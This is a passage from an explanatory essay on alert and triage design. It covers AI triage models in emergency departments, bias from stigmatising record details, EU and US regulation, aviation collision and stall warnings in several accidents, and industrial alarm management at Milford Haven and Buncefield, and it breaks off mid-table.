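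The gain is useful but limited. Nurses in the Californian study made about 109 serious under-triage errors per 10,000 visits. If the hospitals are similar, preventing 12 to 38 of these errors would reduce the total by between a ninth and a third.

The review gives separate results for critical illness. Across four studies of adults, the pooled AUROC was 0.874, and in four direct comparisons the models outperformed conventional triage by 0.065 to 0.120. But results varied so much between studies that the average poorly predicts performance at any one hospital. The evidence on calibration is weaker. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, which appears to be the same review, made calibration one of its main outcomes, yet Yesil reports that most of the prediction models had poorly reported calibration and had not been tested on outside patients.

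Simple scores also compare better with AI models than the headline figures suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2026), a review of 14 studies, reports AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 for NEWS and MEWS, which add up points for abnormal vital signs, and 0.642 to 0.991 for AI models. The highest value may come from overfitting or from information that wouldn't have been available at triage. The review found no prospective or randomised trials, and no evidence that the models reduced deaths or improved patient flow.

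In *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues used records from a hospital in Luzhou, China, to predict critical events within 72 hours of triage. These events included admission to intensive care, insertion of a breathing tube, resuscitation and death. Ordinary logistic regression, with an average AUROC of 0.821, performed almost as well as the best of four machine-learning methods (0.833).

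For detailed analysis, the researchers used a method called XGBoost with a threshold of 0.106, which treats a missed critical event as about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. Of the 553 patients they had set aside, 64 had a critical event. The method flagged 147 patients, including 42 of those 64, and missed the other 22. Its sensitivity of 65.6% is almost the same as the Californian nurses' 65.9%, though the outcomes and patients differ. The researchers had already looked at these 553 patients in an earlier analysis, so they treat the result as exploratory.

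The patients in the study were also much sicker than those in a normal waiting room. The study covers 1,842 of the 61,384 adults whom nurses triaged. All 1,842 went on to observation or hospital care, so the study leaves out anyone the hospital wrongly sent home. In this group, 11.6% had a critical event, and 28.6% of the model's flags were correct. If only 3% of patients had a critical event, and the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stayed the same, fewer than 9% of its flags would be correct.

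Wu and colleagues also excluded 126 patients with a missing measurement. These were only 6% of the candidates, but a nurse may skip the pain score or a temperature reading because a patient needs help at once. The nurse's triage level is also one of the model's inputs, so a nurse who underestimates a patient's urgency may lower the model's estimate too. The researchers therefore also ran the model without that input.

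They assessed calibration more carefully than most, estimating the intercept and slope with confidence intervals. The Brier score was 0.080, compared with 0.102 for a forecast that gives everyone the average risk. They also repeated the analysis for a stricter outcome that counts only intensive care, a breathing tube, resuscitation or death. There were too few deaths to support much further analysis. Only 31 of the 1,842 patients died within 72 hours, which would put about nine deaths in the set of 553, and one more or one fewer missed death would change the sensitivity for deaths by 11 percentage points.

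### One stigmatising detail

A model that ranks patients well from neutral facts can still rank them wrongly when someone adds a remark to the record. In *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested this in a UT Southwestern study of waiting-room decisions, using patients whose outcomes were known.

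The researchers used records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Given neutral summaries of two patients who looked equally sick, the models picked the one who later deteriorated at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons.

Alexander reports that describing a patient as a heavy user of the emergency department switched the model's choice to the healthier patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The heavy-use description did some harm in every model and at both hospitals. Both percentages are maximums, and the results varied a lot between models, so a typical effect is smaller.

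A changed choice may still be rational, because frequent visitors might on average be less likely to deteriorate. The detail would then be real evidence that happened to mislead in these cases. Only patients who got worse were given the detail, so the test can't show how often it would have improved a choice. Comparing different wordings deals with part of this problem. The researchers expressed the same idea both neutrally, for example as an established patient with several chronic conditions, and in stigmatising terms. The stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the two versions may not mean quite the same thing, since chronic conditions are themselves a reason for concern.

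The effect on a full waiting room depends on whether the errors are spread across many labelled patients or concentrated on a few. Suppose a labelled patient competes with nine others who look equally sick, and each comparison has a 9.4% chance of going wrong because of the label. On average, the patient loses less than one place. But if the errors occur together, about one labelled patient in eleven drops behind all nine others, and the rest lose nothing. This is much more dangerous than spreading the errors out, even though the average loss is the same. The study compared patients only in pairs, so its results don't show which pattern would occur.

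Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. However, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested language models for combined effects of sex and race in emergency triage and, as the title indicates, found bias. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports discrimination based on indirect signs of a patient's background, using 32 characteristics, each with a positive and a negative version. The word "Black" may not affect a model's output even when details associated with being Black do. Jarrett recommends testing each tool against real outcomes before use, which seems right given how much the models differed.

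### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

From then on, the maker of a triage system will have to identify and reduce foreseeable health risks. It will also have to test the system against measures and thresholds it set in advance, use suitably representative data, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of patients hospitals will use it on.

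The Act doesn't name the most severely ill as one of those groups. Under the current text, a maker could choose the AUROC over all patients as its measure and report a good score. A regulator could reply that missing a critical patient is the most foreseeable risk of a triage system and ask for evidence on that risk. No one knows whether regulators will do so, because no one has had to comply yet.

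In the United States, the FDA regulates this software only if it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports a health professional's decisions if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must offer recommendations to a professional, and must let the professional independently check the basis for them. Developers of exempt software do not have to give the FDA any evidence of how it performs, including on severe cases.

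The last condition is hard to meet in an emergency, when there is little time to check anything. One example of a device in the FDA's 2022 guidance is software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation.

The most specific US requirement applies to radiology tools that move urgent scans up the worklist. Under 21 CFR 892.2080, the maker has to show that the tool triages effectively, using a test set with enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance and its uncertainty in each. The rule's examples include patients with associated diseases and scans acquired in different ways. Severity isn't among the examples, so FDA reviewers decide whether a maker has to report separate results for the most dangerous cases.

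## Alerts in the cockpit

Most cockpit alerts come from fixed rules that engineers wrote, not from models trained on past cases. A stall warning, for example, sounds when a sensor reading passes a set limit. Anyone with the manual can look up the limit, which makes these systems easier to check than a chatbot or a sepsis score, but they can still fail in the rare moments when pilots most need them.

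### Levels, priorities and silence

The FAA rule that sorts alerts into warnings, cautions and advisories, 14 CFR 25.1322, dates from 1977. The original version prescribed coloured lights, and the FAA rewrote it in 2010 because newer aircraft also use sounds, vibrations and written messages. An alert must now help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do. It must be understandable even when several alerts are active, and it must stop once the condition has ended, so pilots can reasonably take silence to mean that the danger has passed.

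Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2013) gives time-critical alerts the highest priority in any shared display region. Their tones should repeat until the condition ends, and the crew should be able to cancel them only if the noise interferes with their response. The guidance gives the stall warning as an example.

When the FAA proposed the new rule in 2009, it wrote that a condition should not trigger an alert if the crew doesn't need to know about it. Airliners also hold back many lower-priority alerts during takeoff and landing. A message about a minor electrical fault can wait until the aircraft has climbed, because a pilot who saw it at high speed on the runway might abandon the takeoff, which could be more dangerous than the fault. In the terms used for triage, an *inhibition rule* like this raises the decision threshold so far that no level of risk can trigger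 the alert. This is sensible if the suppressed alerts are almost never urgent in that phase of flight.

### From "Traffic, Traffic" to "Climb, Climb"

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about other aircraft. The United States required it on large airliners in 1989, three years after a collision near Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a final report from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, describes how TCAS works.

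TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, and the replies give each one's distance, altitude and rough direction. It calculates the closing speed from the change in distance, then divides the distance by that speed to estimate the time to closest approach. If two aircraft are 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 240 knots, which is 4 miles a minute, the estimate is 30 seconds.

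The time estimate is misleading when aircraft drift together slowly. If two aircraft are 0.2 miles apart and closing at 6 knots, the estimate is two minutes, although a small turn by either pilot could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a distance limit. For an aircraft descending below 900 feet above the ground, it issues a *traffic advisory* when the other aircraft is about 20 seconds from closest approach or 0.3 miles away, whichever comes first.

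A traffic advisory is a voice saying "Traffic, Traffic" and a yellow symbol on a display. It helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, a red alert with an instruction such as "Climb, Climb" or "Descend, Descend". The instruction is never to turn. When both aircraft have the necessary equipment, their systems coordinate instructions so that the aircraft don't both climb. The FAA treats a traffic advisory much like a caution and a resolution advisory much like a warning, because only a resolution advisory always calls for an immediate response.

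During a descent, TCAS inhibition rules block all resolution advisories below 900 feet. Below 400 feet, they also silence the voice for traffic advisories, leaving only the yellow text. Designers chose the original limits because aircraft waiting beside the runway were setting off resolution advisories in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so software could now filter out many of these alerts, but nobody has lowered the limits.

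TCAS also gives unnecessary instructions at higher altitudes. If one aircraft is climbing quickly and is due to level off 1,000 feet below another, TCAS may project that the climb will continue and predict a conflict. It also reacts to aircraft whose pilots are safely keeping them apart by sight.

### Waiting as an option

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces many of these fixed rules with a calculation of expected cost. The calculation resembles the formula for referring patients, but it also determines when to issue an instruction. An early instruction may prove unnecessary, while a late one may not leave enough time to avoid a collision.

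Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an instruction to the pilots carries a penalty of 1. With 40 seconds left, telling the pilots to climb now leaves a 0.1% risk of a near-collision, so the expected penalty is 0.001 × 1,000 + 1 = 2. The system could instead wait ten seconds and give the instruction only if the two aircraft are still in conflict, which has a 5% chance of happening. The risk of a near-collision after the delayed instruction is 1%, so the expected penalty of waiting is 0.05 × (0.01 × 1,000 + 1) = 0.55, and waiting is better.

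With only 20 seconds left, a ten-second delay might leave a 20% risk if the conflict persists. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.05 × (1 + 200), or about 10, so the system should give the instruction now. The chance that the conflict will persist is the same in both cases, and only the time available to escape has changed.

To build the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, engineers calculate the best choice for many situations in advance, working backwards from the moment of closest approach, and store the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates where the aircraft are and how they are moving, allows for errors in those estimates, and looks up the choice with the lowest expected penalty. The NTSB describes the system's threat models as probabilistic and based on machine learning. ACAS X also receives the position and velocity that many aircraft broadcast using ADS-B, a GPS-based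 system.

In FAA simulations cited by the NTSB, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% compared with TCAS and issued 65% fewer alerts. A higher alert threshold alone could not have improved both, so the newer system must be better at telling dangerous encounters from harmless ones. However, these figures are averages over simulated encounters, and as of January 2026 no airline was using ACAS Xa. Its technical standards have existed since 2018, but European regulators recognised them only in March 2025, and no US rule requires airlines to switch.

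### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the Airbus A330's pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The BEA gives an example in which such a blockage could make the indicated airspeed 97 knots instead of 272.

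The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. It still had a stall warning, with a voice repeating "STALL", a cricket sound and a warning light. The warning depends on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which air meets the wing. The system takes the highest valid reading from three sensors and compares it with a limit that falls as the aircraft flies faster. It sets that limit from the highest valid speed reading. Using the highest readings makes the warning come earlier if the sensors disagree.

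Another rule stops the stall warning when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because the system then treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. The sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle properly, and without this rule they could set off false warnings.

A stall warning began 46 seconds after the speed readings failed and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned near the end of the warning. Within seconds, all the measured speeds became invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and would hit the sea less than three minutes later. Because the warning stopped when the speeds were invalid, it also gave the pilots a perverse signal. Lowering the nose, which is how pilots recover from a stall, could raise the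 measured speed above 60 knots and bring the warning back, while pulling the nose up could silence it.

The stall warning was correctly ranked at the top. The inputs failed first, when the probes iced up. The crew then failed to respond to a working warning. The Flight Safety Foundation writes that the crew either thought the warning was false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign of flying too fast. The 60-knot rule failed only after that, and the BEA doesn't list it among the main events that led to the accident. It probably made recovery less likely rather than causing the stall. Flying reports that the investigators still recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds.

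The rule's average performance could not have revealed its fault. Airliners go slower than 60 knots every time they taxi and almost never in flight, so the rule would have been right to suppress the stall warning very close to 100% of the time. It wrongly treated an invalid speed reading as if it meant no danger, and this mattered only in a stall so severe that the speed readings became invalid.

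### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in the two 737 MAX accidents had too many alerts. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* examined how Boeing had assessed the risk, and took its account of the flights from the preliminary accident reports.

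The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which Boeing added because larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS moved the *stabiliser*, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. A high reading from one of the two angle sensors was enough to activate it. On both accident flights the left sensor read too high, by about 20 degrees on one and 59 on the other.

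That single bad reading made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. After the pilots retracted the flaps, it also caused MCAS to start pushing the nose down. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS did so more than 20 times in six minutes.

The pilots needed to follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor and adjusting it by hand. Boeing assumed they would recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel, the force on the control column and the change in the flight path. But the most insistent alert warned of a stall that wasn't happening, and the other alerts pointed to checklists for unreliable speed and altitude.

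Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots had no shaking column or disagreement alerts to deal with. DOT guidance on the alerting rule says that showing compliance may require demonstrating any likely combination of simultaneous alerts. Boeing's test left out the alerts a faulty sensor would cause because it had a different purpose, which was to assess the hazard of an unwanted stabiliser movement.

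Based partly on these assumptions about pilots, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation during normal flight as "major", the second of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating is a kind of urgency ranking because it determines how strict the safety requirements are. The two accidents suggest that Boeing's rating was two levels too low.

On the flight before the Lion Air accident, the same aircraft had the same fault, but a different crew landed it safely. They worked through three checklists, switched off the stabiliser motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The Ethiopian crew also switched the motor off, but the nose was still trimmed down and they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The recorded data suggest that the motor was on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The NTSB found that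 none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

A bad input started both sequences, and the pilots' workload made them worse. The ranking also failed because each alert indicated only its own problem, not because any one alert had the wrong colour. Nothing in the cockpit showed that the alerts might share a cause or which action should come first. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop standards for diagnostic tools that would provide this information.

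Testing each alert alone would have given reassuring results, because the speeds and altitudes did disagree, as the alerts indicated. Testing the stabiliser failure alone would also have been reassuring if pilots handled it well. The danger came from the alerts and the failure occurring together, which neither set of tests would have included.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a CRJ700 airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport at night collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, about 280 feet above sea level. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The airliner had TCAS, but the helicopter had no built-in collision-avoidance system.

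TCAS gave the airliner's crew a traffic advisory about 19 seconds before the collision. The advisory stayed active until impact but never became a resolution advisory, because the aircraft was below 900 feet. The pilots were turning towards a runway at the time, and their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed, but that its activation criteria and altitude limits had made it ineffective.

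The investigators also worked out what other equipment could have shown the crews.

| Seconds before collision | Alert | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Airliner: spoken position of the helicopter | Simulated; not installed |
| 48 | Helicopter: traffic alert on the pilots' tablets | Simulated; helmets couldn't receive the sound |
| 35 | Airliner: second spoken position | Simulated; not installed |
| 27 | Airliner: traffic advisory from ACAS Xa | Simulated; not installed |
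| 19 | Airliner: "Traffic, Traffic" from TCAS | Received |

The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise a collision course, decide what to do and get the aircraft to respond. That left the airliner's crew with less than seven seconds to find the helicopter's lights against those of the city. The "Traffic, Traffic" alert also didn't indicate where to look, so they would first have had to check a display inside the cockpit. They noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

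ACAS Xa would have given the pilots about eight more seconds of warning. But like TCAS, it would not have issued an instruction to climb, because its current altitude limits are the same and block the instruction however accurate the risk estimate is.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each combination of equipment and limits, varying the errors in the position data. It counted near-collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Allowing TCAS to issue resolution advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 65%. ACAS Xa with the same 300-foot limit cut it by more than 90%. Equipping the helicopter with a draft version of ACAS X for rotorcraft cut it by more than 50%, even with the airliner's limits unchanged.

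These results are strong evidence that the inhibition rule mattered in this encounter, but they don't show that 300 feet is the right limit everywhere. The simulated pilots obeyed every first instruction after five seconds, and one simulated accident is not enough to estimate how many safe landings a lower limit would interrupt. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS X and require them only if they prove safe.

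The limit also made the absence of a resolution advisory ambiguous for the pilots. Above 900 feet, it suggests that the threat isn't yet severe, but below that height the system issues no resolution advisories, however severe the threat. When the NTSB asked five pilots from the same airline where the cutoff was, only one answered correctly.

The control tower's software looks for conflicts in three ways but produces the same sound and flashing letters whichever one detects a conflict, so controllers have to judge the severity themselves. The NTSB cites estimates that 81–87% of these alerts are a nuisance, which implies a positive predictive value of at most 19%. The system activated five times in the 18 minutes before the accident. The controller took about six seconds to respond to the final alert, partly because he was talking to another helicopter. The NTSB recommended alerts that reflect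 how severe a conflict is.

The inhibition rule failed in the cockpit, the tower's alerts had no ranking at all, and high workload made both problems worse. But alerts were the last line of defence, and the NTSB lists their limits only as a contributing factor. It identifies the probable cause as mainly the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to act on the known risk, and a reliance on pilots to keep aircraft apart by sight. A helicopter flying along the river's eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to that runway. On such a route, alerts can be justified and still sound so often that people stop responding to them.

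Counting close encounters by location would have revealed the problem. FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 include 4,067 occasions when an airplane and a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other, and 348 when they came within 500 feet. The NTSB's map of these encounters shows a cluster at the accident site. Average figures for TCAS would not have revealed the problem, because the system met its specification and the altitude limits kept nuisance alerts down. The 20% average safety gain for ACAS Xa doesn't reveal it either.

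## Industrial alarms and the operators who answer them

Plant alarms, like most cockpit alerts, go off when a sensor reading crosses a fixed limit. But an aircraft maker designs the alerts for a whole fleet, while each plant sets its own alarms, often thousands of them. In the 1994 accident at the Milford Haven refinery in Britain, operators got more alarms than they could read. In the 2005 accident at the Buncefield fuel depot, also in Britain, operators got no alarm while a tank filled up and overflowed.

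### How an alarm gets its priority

Three documents describe how a plant should manage its alarms. An association of equipment users first issued the guide EEMUA 191 in 1999. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682 began as an adaptation of it. The second edition of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), uses terms close to those in the other two documents.

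The main step is *rationalisation*, a review of every existing or proposed alarm. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* describes how a team from operations, maintenance, safety and other departments does it. For each alarm, the team asks whether it indicates an abnormal condition, whether the operator has to do something about it, and whether another alarm already covers the same condition. If the alarm passes, the team records what will happen if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long the operator has. The priority follows from the consequence and the time. A plant might use a grid like this invented one:

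| Consequence if nobody acts | Over 30 minutes to act | 10–30 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (spoiled product) | Low | Low | Medium |
| Serious (unit shuts down) | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe (fire or injury) | Medium | High | High |

The time available depends on where the alarm limit is and how fast the plant is moving towards danger. Suppose a petrol tank's alarm sounds when there is room for another 300 cubic metres. If petrol flows in at 550 cubic metres an hour, the operator has 33 minutes, and the grid gives the alarm medium priority. At 900 cubic metres an hour, the operator has 20 minutes, and the same alarm should have high priority. Most plants fix priorities in advance, so the team has to assume a flow rate. The safe choice is the fastest plausible rate, but if the team assumes the fastest rate for every alarm, too many will have high priority.

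### Recommended shares and alarm floods

The usual recommendation is for 5% of alarms to be high priority, about 15% medium and 80% low. Emerson, which sells control systems, lists these shares with other common targets and gives limits beyond which a plant should take action.

| Measure | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |
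| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| High-priority alarms | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Medium-priority alarms | About 15% | Over 25% |
| Low-priority alarms | About 80% | Under 50% |

An *alarm flood* is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. *I came across an interesting blog post the other day…*, by the safety consultancy exida, gives ten or more alarms in ten minutes as an example. Emerson's target allows ten, but the one-alarm difference hardly matters because the number is a rule of thumb for what one person can handle. Ten alarms may already be too many if each needs a phone call.

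The 5% is also a benchmark rather than a strict rule, and IEC calls its own distribution of priorities an "example". As exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* points out, the figure can refer either to the alarms configured in the control system or to the alarms operators receive. Suppose a plant's operators receive 1,000 alarms in a week, 50 of them high priority. If one faulty high-priority sensor adds another 300, the high-priority share of alarms received rises from 5% to 27%, while the share of alarms configured stays the same. Emerson's figures and IEC's example are both for alarms received.

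Plants seem to assign high priority to too many alarms. In a student dissertation that compared company alarm records with the standards, Hills found that the high-priority share averaged five to six times the recommended limit, or roughly 25–30% if the limit is 5%. Hills also warns that very frequent repeat alarms distort the measurements, so a few bad sensors could account for part of the excess.

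### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators tried to keep the plant running, but about five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and exploded.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists several causes. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, so it was hard to see that liquid was entering part of the plant but not leaving it. Staff had also modified the plant without assessing the consequences. There were so many alarms that operators responded less effectively.

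In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had shared the alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the recommended maximum.

Better priorities would have helped, but not enough. At the recommended 5%, about 14 of the 275 alarms would have had high priority, or roughly one every 47 seconds. Each would have needed a diagnosis and a response, and these alarms alone would have been a flood for one operator. Priorities help the operator choose which alarm to read first, but they don't show that many alarms have the same cause, which the 737 MAX pilots also needed to know.

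An alarm flood can occur without any false alarms. When one valve sticks, the pressure, level and flow around it may all go outside their limits. Each resulting alarm is correct, so testing the alarms separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

Such a flood would barely show in yearly averages. A plant can spend up to 1% of its time in flood, or about 88 hours a year, and still meet the target in Emerson's list. Eleven minutes is 0.002% of a year. An operator who receives 12 alarms an hour gets about 105,000 a year, so another 275 would raise the average by about a quarter of one percent.

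### Buncefield, 2005

Buncefield was a large fuel depot north of London. *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority (the safety regulator and the Environment Agency acting together), explains the accident there. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began to deliver unleaded petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room. At 3:05 the next morning the reading stopped rising, but the tank kept filling.

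The system had three high-level alarms, each set higher than the last, but all three used the reading from the stuck gauge, so none could sound. An independent switch, set above them, should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves, but it didn't work either. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. It formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 6:01. More than 40 people were injured, none fatally, and the fire lasted five days.

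The switch had a test lever, which had to be padlocked in the working position after a test. The firm that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and didn't fit it. Testing therefore gave false reassurance, because it could leave the switch unable to work.

A backup is useful only if it works when the first device fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gauge sticks during one filling in 100 and that an independent switch fails one time in 100. Both will fail in one filling in 10,000. If the switch is already broken, the tank is unprotected in one filling in 100, and the depot's staff will see no difference until the gauge sticks during a filling that nobody stops in time.

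Tank 912's gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. They didn't enter these failures in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often they happened. The usual measures of alarm performance wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they count alarms that sound. A gauge stuck below its alarm limits triggers fewer alarms, which makes the figures look better.

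The Competent Authority writes that control room staff had a practice of "working to alarms", relying on an alarm to tell them when a tank was nearly full. If the gauge didn't move, they had little other information. They could see the full status of only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. They had no independent information about the flow in two of the three pipelines. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline that fed Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Even at the lower rate, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity would have flowed in after the gauge stuck and before the tank overflowed, if all of the petrol went into that tank.

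The alarms had also lost some of their meaning. Because storage space was short, supervisors sometimes let tanks fill past the "high" alarm and occasionally the "high-high" one. Each of the eight supervisors used the alarms differently. One asked for a backup switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. Supervisors also used an alarm clock as an extra reminder that a tank was getting full.

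Software can easily detect a stuck gauge by comparing the level with the expected flow. The Competent Authority says that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the two disagreed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says instead that such a function was already installed but apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912. In both accounts, the software treated an unchanging level as normal, much as the 60-knot rule on Air France 447 treated an invalid speed as no danger.

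Too many alarms can also lead people to switch the alarm system off. On 22 January 2018, a gas well in Oklahoma blew out and the fire killed five workers. CSB's *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9*, the official US investigation, lists "Alarm System Off" among its findings. According to The Chemical Engineer's *CSB calls for new onshore drilling rules after blowout kills five*, the investigators think somebody may have switched it off because it produced so many alarms about harmless conditions, a plausible but unproven explanation.

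### Why most alarms can be false

The rarer emergencies are, the larger the share of alarms that are false, as the triage example with 1,000 people showed. Suppose that a detector checks 100,000 cases, of which one in 1,000 is an emergency, and that it finds 90% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases.

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
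| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are true, or 1.8%. With sensitivity s, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the general formula is

positive predictive value = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Finding every emergency would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 2.0%. To make half of the alarms true, the plant would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.09%. When emergencies are rare, reducing false alarms raises this share far more than catching the last few emergencies does.

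Under the threshold formula, answering every alarm is still worthwhile if a missed emergency is more than about 56 times as bad as an unnecessary response (4,995/90), which may well be true in a refinery. But the formula assumes that every unnecessary response is equally bad, and an operator who has just dealt with 50 false alarms may have no time for the next alarm.

The same detector is almost always right when it stays silent. Only 10 of the 94,915 cases without an alarm are emergencies, or about one in 9,500. This reliability also keeps operators from noticing when the detector stops working, because a dead detector is silent in every case and is still wrong only once in 1,000 cases.

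False alarms also add up across a plant. If 3,000 alarms each sound falsely once every 250 hours, or about every ten days, the control room gets 12 false alarms an hour, enough to use up one operator's whole recommended allowance.

### How people respond

Psychologists distinguish *compliance*, acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, assuming all is well when it doesn't. The drilling crew's disabled alarm suggests a loss of compliance, while Buncefield is a case of too much reliance.

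In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had people work on another task while alarms of differing reliability sounded. About 90% of the participants answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% answered all of them or none. Matching the share is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% are true and a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to answer every alarm, but someone who matches the share will ignore 70% of the true ones.

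An operator who answered 1.8% of the alarms from the detector in the table at random would respond to fewer than two of the 100 emergencies, although the detector found 90. This isn't a forecast, because real operators can look at other readings before they decide, and the experiment didn't use alarms that were false so often. But it shows why a detector's sensitivity can be a poor guide to how many emergencies the operator and detector catch together.

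In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared the effects of false alarms and misses. They asked 32 people to track a moving target while using an automated detector to monitor a system for faults. The detector tended to give false alarms for some participants and to miss faults for others. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did. They weakened both compliance and reliance, whereas misses seemed to affect only reliance. Lowering a threshold to catch more emergencies may therefore do more harm than the number of false alarms suggests, because it also changes how people respond to true alarms.

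Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed 20 such studies in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* and estimated that a detector less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. Applying this limit to a refinery would be a mistake, because faults are rarer there than in the laboratory. Laboratory faults have to be fairly common, or a participant would see hardly any in an hour. At the same accuracy, a far larger share of alarms is therefore real in the laboratory than in a plant. The detector in the table is right in 95% of all cases, yet 98% of its alarms are false.

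A graded alarm indicates how likely an emergency is, which might help people choose which alarms to answer. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, again with a tracking task and a monitoring task. They indicated the likelihood with colours in one version and spoken messages in another. Graded alarms could improve how participants divided their attention, and didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

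The arithmetic supports grading but also shows a risk for the worst cases. Suppose that the detector's 5,085 alarms now come in two colours:

| Alarm | Emergencies | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |
| Amber | 30 | 4,895 | 0.6% |

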